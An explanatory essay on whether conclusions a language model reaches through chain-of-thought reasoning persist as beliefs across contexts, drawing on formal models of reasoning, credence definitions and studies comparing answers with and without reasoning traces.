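# Whether conclusions a language model reaches in chain-of-thought become stable beliefs across contexts

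## What happens to a conclusion when the reasoning ends

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps often help them reach answers they would otherwise miss.

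A person who works something out usually knows it for at least a while afterward, and can use it the next day in a conversation about something else. With a language model, it is much less clear whether a conclusion reached through reasoning becomes a belief the model holds generally or exists only in the conversation where the model wrote it down.

For example, someone asks a model which chemical element's atomic number equals the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died. The model writes that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, then answers "radon". This is correct. Tesla was born on 10 July 1856 and died on 7 January 1943, about six months before his 87th birthday. Subtracting only the years gives 87, the atomic number of francium, so francium is a natural wrong answer.

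### Weights, context and session

The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in its network influences the others. They start random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to text. Whatever the model can produce about Tesla or the periodic table without looking it up comes from the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news outlet that covers AI, stresses that developers freeze the weights when they release a model, and that telling the model in a chat that it did a good job changes none of them. This is still the norm; in October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as "largely static".

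*Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, defines the context as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. So each word the model writes becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next one.

A session is one conversation with its own starting context. It shares nothing with other conversations unless a person or a program passes text between them. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless", and that a conversation continues because the earlier messages and replies are resent with each new request. Software can do this automatically without the user noticing, which makes chats feel more continuous than they are.

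A model's reasoning trace is the series of steps it writes before its final answer. In the Tesla case, the trace is the sentence about his age and the sentence about element 86. A direct answer is one with no trace before it, for instance because the user asked for only the element's name. To answer "radon" directly, the network has to combine the two facts internally without writing either down, which researchers call latent reasoning. They call the question a two-hop question, as in the title of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), because one fact leads to the next.

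### Following the conclusion

Before the model writes anything, its context holds the question and perhaps some standing instructions from the developer. Neither "86" nor "radon" appears there. The model draws the age from its weights and writes that Tesla died at 86.

From then on, the number is part of the input. As the network processes each token, it computes internal "key" and "value" vectors, which the system caches so that later tokens can draw on them. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory, a term for information that stays available without any change to the weights. The next step is also easier because the text already contains "86". The model only has to name the element with that atomic number, which is in any periodic table, instead of finding Tesla's age and the matching element together.

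Once "radon" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later word the model generates in the session. If the user asks whether "it" is a gas at room temperature, the model can take "it" to mean radon and say yes. A wrong conclusion carries over in the same way. If the model had subtracted the years and arrived at francium, its follow-up answer would probably have described a metal.

Even within a session, a model may not reliably retain its conclusions. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as a context grows. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI systems, adds that models tend to neglect the middle of a long context in favour of its beginning and end. Software may also remove text from the context. For several older Claude models and all Haiku models, Anthropic's small ones, the system removes earlier reasoning from the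 conversation when the user sends a new message, while more recent large models keep it by default. After such a removal, the answer "radon" remains, but the intermediate result "86" may well be gone. If it is, and the user asks how old Tesla was, the model has to get the age from its weights again or work backwards from radon.

The user now closes the conversation and opens a new one, with no stored text carried over. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses $p(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ when its context already contains the text $c$, and $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ for the probability when there is no earlier text. Let $x$ be the Tesla question with a request for an immediate answer, and let $c$ be the first conversation. Within that conversation, the model answers from $p(y \mid x, c)$, and we would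 expect nearly all of the probability to fall on radon. In the new session, it answers from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, which depends only on the weights and the question. The weights have not changed, so this probability is the same as if the first conversation had never taken place.

When a session ends, the model loses its conclusion more completely than a person who forgets one. A person who has forgotten a result will often find it faster the second time or recognise it on sight, but the model's first session leaves nothing behind that could have such an effect.

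*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights combined with a particular text in the context. Smolin and Wilder expect instances of one model to share many beliefs, because training put much of their knowledge in the weights they share. They also expect instances to differ, because each may have seen different evidence, or may have reasoned differently from the same starting text since the choice of words is partly random. In these terms, an instance concluded that the element is radon, but this doesn't settle whether the model did.

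### Where a conclusion can be kept

The conclusion can be held in the context, in an external store of text, or in the weights. Liang and colleagues use much the same division, under the names working memory, explicit external memory and parametric memory. The literature does not use these labels consistently. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, counts the cached values from the current context as a form of parametric memory, together with the weights, even though some of these caches vanish with the session and an edit to the weights lasts. Persistence, which the survey treats as a separate dimension, is more useful than these labels for understanding what happens to a conclusion.

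An external store is a file or database outside the network, and is normally the reason a chatbot appears to remember a user. Transformer compares such a chatbot to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. If a program saves the line "the Tesla element is radon", the line has no effect on the model until some procedure selects it and places it in the context of a new session, where it works like any other text. The program may instead record only that the user asked about Tesla, the search may fail to find the right note, or someone may have edited the note in the meantime. Products differ in what they save and in what form.

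The model's weights can also store the conclusion, but ordinary use does not put it there. A developer would have to train the model further, for instance on text that states the conclusion. The conclusion could then appear in every session without a saved note or reasoning trace in the context. It would also be hard to inspect or undo, which Han and colleagues describe as a general drawback of storing information in the weights.

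There is commercial interest in closing this gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that whatever a model learns in a session is "ephemeral and wasted" unless it gets back into the weights. Google's sleep framework is a method for putting it there. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model alternates between use and an offline phase, when it moves what it picked up into longer-lasting weights. The article treats the design as one Google hasn't shipped yet. So the claim that a session leaves the weights unchanged describes how companies deploy models today, and a product built on the sleep framework would need a different analysis.

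### Three questions inside the word "stable"

Someone who asks whether the radon conclusion is stable could mean any of three things.

Asking whether a conclusion persists across contexts could mean asking about carry-over, a causal effect of the conclusion in one context on answers in another. Carry-over can be tested by running the later session both with and without the earlier one having taken place, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the answers. If the model's weights are fixed and no text is stored from the earlier session, the answers can differ only by chance.

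They could be asking about re-derivation, where the model reasons afresh in a new context and arrives at radon again. A model might do this a hundred times out of a hundred without carrying anything over from earlier contexts, as a pocket calculator gives the same product each time without storing the last one. The model might also get the subtraction wrong occasionally, or when the question is worded differently.

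Or they could be asking whether the model's direct and reasoned answers agree, for example whether it also says "radon" when it has to answer immediately. Only measurement can show how often models do this on two-hop questions.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. These cases are hypothetical, and "conclusion" in each means the one from the first session.

| Case | Carry-over | Re-derivation | Direct and reasoned answers agree |
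|---|---|---|---|
| The first session reached radon. New sessions receive no stored text. With a trace the model always gets radon; without one it says "gold". | No | Yes | No |
| As above, except that the model says "radon" without a trace as well. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first session reached radon by luck. In new sessions the model says "francium", with or without a trace. | No | No | Yes |
| The first session slipped and reached francium, and a program saved that as a note. New sessions receive the note and say "francium" at once, but a new trace corrects it to radon. | Yes | No | No |

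An observer cannot tell some of these cases apart. If "radon" appears in two successive sessions, a note may have carried it over or the model may have worked it out again. False conclusions are easier to trace. If an experimenter plants "francium" in the first session and it appears in later ones much more often than the model's usual error rate would predict, something carried it over. When the model answers "radon" directly, without written reasoning, the source of the answer is also unclear. The network may have combined the two facts internally, learned the answer from training text that contained this question, or guessed.

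### The thesis of context-bound closure

In logic, a set of beliefs is closed under a rule of inference if it contains every conclusion the rule yields from those beliefs. Someone with closed beliefs who accepts that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon also accepts that the element in the question is radon. People often don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and reasoning helps them reach some of the missing conclusions.

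The thesis of context-bound closure is that reasoning leads a model to accept a conclusion only in the context that contains the reasoning. In any other context, the model may accept the premises without accepting the conclusion.

Part of this follows from how the model works, because if the weights stay fixed and no text passes between sessions, the earlier reasoning cannot affect the later session. An experiment that found no carry-over under those conditions would therefore be very weak support for the claim. The contestable part is the word "adds", which implies that the model did not already accept the conclusion before it wrote the steps.

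Evidence for the thesis would be a model that, in new sessions, can directly give Tesla's age at death and name element 86, but fails the combined question unless it can write a trace. The evidence would be stronger if changing "86" to "87" in the trace changed the answer to francium, since that would show that the answer depends on the written steps.

The thesis would be in doubt if the model answered "radon" directly in new sessions and under different wordings, and used the answer, for example by saying at once that the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age is a gas. It would also be in doubt if the network's internal activity showed signs of radon before the model had written any reasoning. In both cases the trace would be spelling out a conclusion the model had already reached. Training could also undermine the thesis, if a model trained on only the two premises came to state the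 conclusion in contexts without any reasoning.

Stored notes are harder to score. A note that reads "the Tesla element is radon" brings the conclusion into a new context without the reasoning. Read strictly, the thesis rules this out. A defender would probably amend it to cover contexts that contain either the reasoning or its result, which seems fair but weakens the thesis.

Reliable re-derivation is the more serious difficulty, because what it shows depends on the definition of belief. On a looser view, a model that dependably concludes the element is radon when asked already believes it, and so believed it before the first session began. On a stricter view, the model must hold the belief before it starts reasoning. A hundred fresh traces that all end in radon would therefore count against the thesis only on the looser view.

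## The formal argument that reasoning closes beliefs only within a context

The philosopher John Broome asks whether a person can become rational by reasoning. He uses "rationality" to mean order among the attitudes someone holds at one time, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences, and "reasoning" to mean forming a new attitude from existing ones by following a rule that seems right to the person. In one of his examples, someone believes that platypuses lay eggs and that if they lay eggs, they are not mammals, and so concludes that platypuses are not mammals. The conclusion is false, but the person now believes what follows from their other beliefs.

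*A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2019) formalizes Broome's account mathematically to examine whether people who know a requirement of rationality can reason their way to meeting it. Most writers on rationality list its requirements as if they can. The paper defines exactly what reasoning can add to a set of beliefs, which makes it useful here. It discusses only people, so applying its results to a language model with fixed weights is an inference.

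### Reasoning as adding attitudes

Dietrich and colleagues represent an attitude as a content paired with a type, so that $(\text{it rains}, \text{bel})$ is the belief that it rains. All the attitudes a person holds at a given time make up their constitution, $C$. A reasoning rule $r = (P, c)$ has a set of premise attitudes $P$ and a conclusion attitude $c$. If the person holds everything in $P$, the rule adds $c$. Otherwise it does nothing:

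$$C|r = \begin{cases} C \cup \{c\} & \text{if } P \subseteq C \\ C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the Tesla example, $P$ contains the beliefs that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and $c$ is the belief that the element in question is radon. A person's rules form a reasoning system $S$. Applying the rules to $C$ until they add nothing new gives $C|S$, the smallest set that contains $C$ and is closed under the rules.

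Rules of this kind never remove an attitude or start from the lack of one. Both limits come from Broome, who thinks explicit reasoning works on contents that a person can bring to mind. A person who lacks a belief has no such content to reason from. They can conclude "I ought to give up my belief in $p$", but that adds another belief, and the belief in $p$ stays until something other than reasoning removes it.

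A requirement of rationality is a condition on the whole constitution. Most of the familiar ones have one of these forms.

| Requirement | Condition on $C$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If $P \subseteq C$, then $c \in C$ | Anyone who believes that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon believes that the Tesla element is radon. |
| Consistency | $F \not\subseteq C$, for a forbidden set $F$ | Nobody believes both that the Tesla element is radon and that it is francium. |
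| Completeness | $C \cap U \neq \varnothing$, for a set $U$ of options | Everyone believes either that the Tesla element is a gas or that it is not. |

A reasoning system achieves a requirement if $C|S$ satisfies it for every possible starting point $C$. Closedness alone would be trivial to achieve, because a person who had every conceivable rule would end up with every conceivable attitude, including contradictory ones, and so would never lack a conclusion. Dietrich and colleagues therefore also ask whether reasoning preserves consistency, meaning that it never turns a set of attitudes that a rational person could hold into one that no rational person could hold.

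### What reasoning can and cannot achieve

Reasoning can achieve every closedness requirement of any theory of rationality while preserving consistency (Theorem 1). The proof gives the person one rule for each closedness requirement, with the same premises and conclusion, so no required conclusion is missing after reasoning. Consistency is preserved if the starting constitution $C$ fits inside some fully rational constitution $C^*$. Because $C^*$ is rational, it already contains every conclusion the rules could add to $C$, so $C|S$ fits inside $C^*$ too. Someone whose beliefs are consistent and who accepts the two Tesla premises can therefore add "radon" without contradicting themselves.

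By Theorem 2, however, no reasoning system achieves any consistency requirement. For example, a person who believes both that the element is radon and that it is francium will still hold both beliefs when their reasoning ends, because reasoning in the formal model only adds attitudes. Even if they conclude that they must give up one of the two, that conclusion only adds a third belief.

By Theorem 3, reasoning can achieve completeness requirements, but usually only by making some people inconsistent. A rule with no premises, such as "always believe that the Tesla element is a gas", gives everyone a view. But it also applies to a person who believes that the element is francium and that francium is a metal, and it makes that person's beliefs inconsistent. More generally, a system that achieves a completeness requirement must give some option in $U$ even to a person with no attitudes. Having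 more attitudes never stops a rule from applying, so the system gives that same option to everybody. Almost nothing worth believing is compatible with every consistent set of attitudes, so somebody usually ends up inconsistent.

Only the closedness result supports the claim that reasoning closes beliefs within a context, because it shows that reasoning is well suited to adding the consequences of existing beliefs. However, the result concerns a single constitution, while a model in use has many contexts. To apply the result to such a model, we need a way to say what a language model believes.

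### A credence for language models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Are Language Models Rational?* They first question whether models have beliefs at all. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict it badly, and false representations might predict it perfectly well. They therefore hold that such models do not generally have beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by making truth a standard for those states. They concede that human raters reward what they think is true, which ties the states to truth less closely.

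For models that do have beliefs, they define a credence from the probabilities of different replies to the question "Is it the case that $p$?". The assent probability $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" or "sure", and the dissent probability $ds(p)$ is the same for ways of disagreeing. The credence is the share of assent in the two:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

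Using $as(p)$ alone would set the credence too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice. They leave out replies like "I am certain that $p$" so that they can still test whether a model's stated certainty matches its credence.

The definition captures only what they call revealed belief, and it would give the wrong number for a model that lies. Goldstein raises a deeper objection in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He argues that a person's beliefs lead to action by combining with desires, whereas a model's token probabilities determine its output directly. If that is right, $cr(p)$ may be a well-defined number without being a degree of belief. The argument about contexts does not depend on whether it is one, because the argument can be stated in terms of the model's dispositions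 to assent.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that aims at truth ought to have coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the axioms of probability. They rely on a result by the philosopher James Joyce about the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Joyce showed that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better whatever is true. For example, whether or not $p$ is true, a model with credence 0.6 in both $p$ and not-$p$ scores $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, and with 0.5 in each it would score 0.50.

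They do not think that norms for changing beliefs over time apply to present models. The standard norm is Bayesian updating, which specifies how a person should adjust their credences to new evidence, and they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. People get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others in conversation, and a language model by itself perceives nothing. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training or editing it, but that is an outside intervention rather than the model's own rational response. The coherence norms apply to the model in whatever state results.

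The argument is weaker for conversation than for perception. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user's message in the context looks a lot like being told something. They do not explain why it shouldn't count as evidence. This matters less for a reasoning trace than one might expect, as an example shows.

### Credence relative to a context

Hofweber and colleagues define credence for a question on its own. Extending the definition to a question that comes after some other text $c$ is straightforward:

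$$cr_c(p) = \frac{as_c(p)}{as_c(p) + ds_c(p)},$$

where $as_c(p)$ and $ds_c(p)$ are the probabilities of assent and dissent when the context already contains $c$. The notation $p(y \mid x, c)$ from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* works the same way.

Let $p$ be the claim that radon is the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The numbers in this example are invented.

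| Context | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence in $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After a trace that reaches radon | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Question alone, in a later isolated session | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row matches the first, as it does for any isolated session. The match is exact because the credence depends on the probabilities, not on which reply the model samples.

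Suppose that in every row the model's credence is 0.95 that Tesla died at 86 and 0.99 that element 86 is radon. By the axioms of probability, its credence that both are true should be at least $0.95 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.94$. Since $p$ follows from both, its credence in $p$ should also be at least 0.94. Given only the question, its credence in $p$ is 0.60, so its credences are incoherent. After the trace, its credence in $p$ is 0.98, which meets the bound, but in the later session its credences are incoherent again.

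The trace gives the model no new information about Tesla, so it isn't evidence in the usual sense, and an ideally coherent model would not have needed it. It corrects an incoherence among beliefs the model holds at one time, so doubts about Bayesian updating do little to weaken the argument. Hofweber and colleagues accept that coherence norms apply to models trained for truthfulness.

### Stating the thesis

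To get from credences to beliefs, let $B(c)$ be the set of claims in which the model has a credence of at least some threshold $t$ in context $c$. In the example, $t$ could be 0.8. Let $r$ be a trace that derives $p$ from the premises $P$. The thesis of context-bound closure then has two parts. One describes what the trace does where it stands:

$$P \subseteq B(\varnothing), \quad p \notin B(\varnothing), \quad p \in B(r).$$

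The model accepts the premises without the trace but accepts the conclusion only with it. The other part, isolation, is that for any context $c'$ containing no text from $r$ or from anything based on it, $cr_{c'}(p)$ is the same whether or not the model ever wrote $r$.

Isolation follows from the fixed weights, so only the first part needs testing for a given model and conclusion. It fails if the model already accepts $p$ before reasoning, or if the model writes out valid steps but still rejects $p$ when asked.

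In the terms of Dietrich and colleagues, each context has its own constitution $B(c)$, and reasoning changes only the constitution of the context where it happens. A reasoning rule also applies only when all its premises are in the same constitution. If a user tells the model one obscure fact in one session and a second in another, the model can't combine them in either session.

The choice of threshold affects whether a model's beliefs are closed under logic. Goldstein describes a model that gives probability 0.4 to each of two incompatible claims, $A$ and $B$, and so 0.8 to "$A$ or $B$". If the model always gives the likelier answer, it denies $A$, denies $B$ and affirms "$A$ or $B$". With a threshold of 0.5, its beliefs are not closed under simple logic, although its credences are coherent and leave nothing for reasoning to correct. So a model's failure to believe a consequence of its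 beliefs does not by itself show that it has failed to think something through. The radon case does show this, because the model's credence of 0.60 in the conclusion is below the minimum that its credences in the premises allow.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a belief as stable if its probability stays above a threshold conditional on any other proposition the model does not reject. The graded version is the proportion of those propositions under which the belief stays above the threshold, so a belief that does so for 150 of 200 would score 0.75. This tests whether a belief withstands additional text, whereas a conclusion that depends on a reasoning trace disappears when the trace is removed.

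Goldstein also comes close to this thesis when discussing a possible reply to the charge that language models are incoherent. The inconsistent answers arise when each question goes to a fresh instance. If the questions are asked in a single conversation, the earlier answers are part of the prompt, and a sufficiently powerful model could keep its later answers consistent with them. One could then say that each context has its own agent, which is gone once another context replaces it. Goldstein compares this to a person whose bets are incoherent unless they remember their earlier bets.

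Goldstein presents this as a possible response but does not endorse it. It also addresses the slightly different question of whether everything said within one conversation can be coherent. Context-bound closure adds that, in other contexts, the model accepts the premises without accepting the conclusion. Neither Goldstein nor Hofweber and colleagues make that additional claim.

### What the argument leaves open

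A conclusion the model reaches in one context can carry over to others if software saves it in a note, or if a developer trains the model on conclusions it has drawn, as in Deductive Closure Training.

Even where it holds, isolation does nothing to rule out re-derivation. Suppose that in the later session the model may reason before it says yes or no. With probability 0.9 it writes a trace that reaches radon, after which it assents with probability 0.98. With probability 0.1 it slips and reaches francium, after which it assents with probability 0.05. (These numbers are invented too, and assume that it always ends with yes or no.) Its overall probability of assent is

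$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.887.$$

That is above the threshold of 0.8, while its immediate credence of 0.60 is below it. Which number is the model's credence depends on what counts as assent. Hofweber and colleagues count sequences of several tokens, such as "I couldn't agree more", but they don't discuss whether a page of reasoning that ends in "yes" would qualify. Counting it would mean adopting the looser view of belief, on which the thesis is false for this conclusion, while counting only immediate replies would mean adopting the stricter view. The mathematics doesn't determine which view is correct.

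Some conclusions also vary between traces without any error in the reasoning. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, consider someone who intends to visit Venice and thinks the boat and the train are equally good ways to get there. This person can reason to an intention to take either one. The later model allows for this with rules $(P, K)$, which add any one member of a set $K$ of rival conclusions, provided the person doesn't already hold one of them. One of their explanations is that the person doesn't add a second intention because they remember the first.

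Applying this to a language model is again an inference, but it suggests that the text of the conversation serves as the model's memory. Once the model has written that it will take the boat, it has a reason not to choose the train later in that session. A new session lacks that text, so the model may well plan a train journey. Each plan would be reasonable in its own session. Smolin and Wilder sample several traces from the same starting text to measure how far instances diverge in this way.

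Latent reasoning is a separate gap in the argument. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a rule tailored to each conclusion, so that each takes a single step. Dietrich and colleagues consider this psychologically unrealistic, and note that a person with fewer, more general rules has less to store but needs more steps. A written trace resembles the system with fewer rules and more steps. A network that combines both Tesla facts internally and immediately outputs "radon" behaves as if it had the tailored rule. The theorem doesn't establish which kind of system a given model has. If the model has the tailored rule, $p$ was in $B(\varnothing)$ before it wrote anything.

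### When a trace corrects itself

In the formal model of Dietrich and colleagues, reasoning cannot retract a belief, though reasoning traces often appear to do so. Asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a language model might get the age wrong and write that the element is francium, then notice the mistake and change its answer to radon. The sentence about francium remains in the context because the model adds text and does not erase it.

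If credence is the measure, correction removes a belief. The model's credence in francium might be 0.85 after the first sentence and 0.03 after the correction (these numbers are also invented), so francium drops out of $B(c)$ even though the text only grew. The rule that reasoning only adds attitudes therefore does not hold for $B(c)$. Theorem 2 would apply directly if the model's constitution were the set of claims in its text, since the trace now contains both "francium" and "radon" and no further writing will remove either, but that set is a poor account of what the model accepts.

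A defender of Broome could reply that reasoning added the belief in radon and some other process then removed the belief in francium. Dietrich and colleagues describe several ways this could happen in people. Reasoning may undermine the grounds for a belief, which then fades on its own, or a new belief may keep a conflicting one from being refreshed. The second mechanism fits language models fairly well, because a model recomputes its credence from the whole text each time someone asks.

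Drucker (2021), in *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)*, rejects the restriction even for people. In his example, someone concludes that the bear that broke into a store came from the local zoo, then remembers that the local circus has a bear too. They reason, "So whatever broke into the store didn't necessarily come from the local zoo." This conclusion expresses the loss of a belief without describing it, and it seems to follow from a good argument. By this standard, a model that writes "so it isn't necessarily francium" has reasoned its way out of a belief.

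The dispute is about whether losing the belief is something the person does or something that happens to them. That distinction is hard to make in a language model, where the same computation writes the correction and lowers the credence. A model can also abandon a provisional conclusion without ever having written it down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks the leading answer in models that reason through internal steps. In one variant, 32% of cases had a reversal, in which one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. The model moved to the correct answer in 52% of reversals. A leading answer is not necessarily a belief, however.

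When the rejected text does stay, it seems to keep having an effect. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took traces that had ended in wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, cut them off after a failed approach, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the failed part deleted, and with a short summary in its place. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

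| Model and edit | Failed part kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed part | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed part | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed part | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed part | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

If abandoning an idea fully removed its influence, deleting it should make little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully "unsee" their earlier mistakes. But the result probably overstates how much influence survives an explicit correction. They chose only traces that had gone wrong and cut the text at the end of the failed part, so the model may not yet have written that it was wrong. They also use "failed" to mean abandoned, and an abandoned idea is not always false.

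Some researchers get around the problem by deleting the text. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model signals when to backtrack, and the surrounding software cuts the context down to an earlier point. The software can also insert a brief note, not written by the model, on what went wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sketches a similar idea for grading reasoning, in which the reasoning is treated as a graph of steps, retracted steps can be deleted, and only the rest is judged. Deletion provides the removal that, by Theorem 2, reasoning can't, but it does so from outside, much as editing the weights does on Hofweber and colleagues' account. It also removes any correct intermediate results in the deleted part, unless the note preserves them.

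Corrections, like other conclusions, are bound to their context. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that models should have been able to recognise. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked separately. They let the model continue after its wrong answer to see whether it would retract the answer. Llama 3.1 8B retracted about 26% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind, Qwen2.5 7B 11% and Olmo2 7B 13%. These are small models from 2024, and the study leaves out reasoning models, which retract much more often.

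Yang and Jia also trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats an answer as correct. Models tended to retract answers that the classifier marked as disbelieved and to stand by wrong answers that it marked as believed. Shifting the internal activity towards disbelief made them retract more than 70% of the time, while shifting it towards belief brought retractions close to zero. Yang and Jia conclude that a model's "momentary" belief while answering can contradict what it knows when asked in another conversation. That supports tying belief to a context, but they measured momentary belief from internal activity and knowledge from answers to questions, so some of the disagreement could come from the methods.

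## Comparisons of answers with and without reasoning

Many recent models have a setting, which developers call "thinking", that makes the model write a reasoning trace before it answers. The weights are the same whether the setting is on or off, so researchers can ask a model the same question both ways and see how often the answers agree.

Alibaba's open Qwen3 models normally write their reasoning trace between two markers. To turn thinking off, the software puts an empty trace into the context after the question, and the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning.

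### Trivia questions

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, used this switch on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly with thinking off and with thinking on. The figures are percentages of all questions, and model sizes are in billions of weights.

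| Qwen3 model | Right with thinking off | Wrong, then right with thinking | Right, then wrong with thinking | Right with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| 4B | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| 8B | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| 32B | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Thinking raises the 8B model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, but it changes many more answers than the 4.2-point gain suggests. About one in seven of the questions the model got right without thinking become wrong with it, and about a quarter of those it got wrong become right. At every model size, between 16% and 19% of questions switch between right and wrong. The rate of disagreement between the two modes must be higher, because a model that is wrong in both may have given two different wrong answers.

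Some of this switching is due to chance. Wang and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so two runs in the same mode would also have differed, and the table doesn't include that baseline. If a model got a certain kind of question right half the time in either mode, a quarter of those questions would land in each of the two middle columns by chance. Chance alone would fill the two columns equally, on average, so the net gain of about four points for the three largest models is better evidence that thinking has an effect than either column is by itself.

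In one example, the model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Traces that lead the model away from a correct answer often contain phrases such as "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues suggest that a trivia question usually depends on one fact, and that thinking gives the model no new evidence about it. If the model is unsure of the fact, longer reasoning gives it more chances to introduce a false association.

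They define the value of thinking on a question $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \mu_T(x) - \mu_N(x),$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the expected scores with and without thinking. For Christmas Island this is presumably negative. They also used the idea in training, by scoring each reasoned answer against direct answers to the same question as well as against other reasoned ones. This raised the 8B model's average accuracy with thinking on six factual benchmarks from 27.6% to 29.6%.

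The Christmas Island case shows that a model's reasoned answer is not always a better guide to its beliefs than its direct answer. If either answer reflects what the weights encode about the island, it is more likely the direct one.

### Questions that combine known facts

A trace makes far more difference when a question needs two facts. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced a measure for this, the compositionality gap. Let $K$ be the set of two-hop questions for which a model can answer both component questions, and let $W$ be the questions in $K$ that it gets wrong when it has to combine them. Then

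$$\text{gap} = \frac{|W|}{|K|}.$$

Because the count covers only $K$, a missing fact cannot explain the failure. Press and colleagues found a substantial gap in several models, and it persisted in models with up to 175 billion weights.

A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut. For example, one question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the Games in 1984. But Johansson is also American, so a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without working out the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked a test set by Press and colleagues against a public training corpus. For 85% of the questions, the person and the answer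 appeared together in at least one document.

Yang and colleagues then built a stricter test. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together. They dropped any question that a model could answer with the person's name removed, and any direct answer in which the model wrote out the intermediate step. They then measured the share of remaining questions that a model answered correctly when it knew both facts, which is one minus the compositionality gap.

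GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, combined its known facts 92.8% of the time with a reasoning trace and 7.6% of the time without one. It almost never answered a question correctly without a trace but incorrectly with one. So on roughly 85% of these questions, GPT-4o had the premises but reached the conclusion only when the context contained the reasoning, as the thesis of context-bound closure predicts.

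However, the result depends heavily on the kind of fact that links the two halves of the question.

| Model, answering directly | All questions | Linked by a country | Linked by a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |

A country-linked question might ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. Of the 7,232 cases in the test, 6,975 are linked by a year and only 166 by a country, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance on year-linked cases. A more balanced set would have produced a much smaller gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on countries because country facts appeared together, or already combined, more often in the training data. The link in the Tesla question is the number 86, which is more like a year than a country, so a model of that generation would probably have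 done badly on it without a reasoning trace.

Newer models are better at combining facts without reasoning, though not over long chains of facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off, using questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They made the questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and scored each model only on chains where it knew every fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time. None got above 12% with four or more facts.

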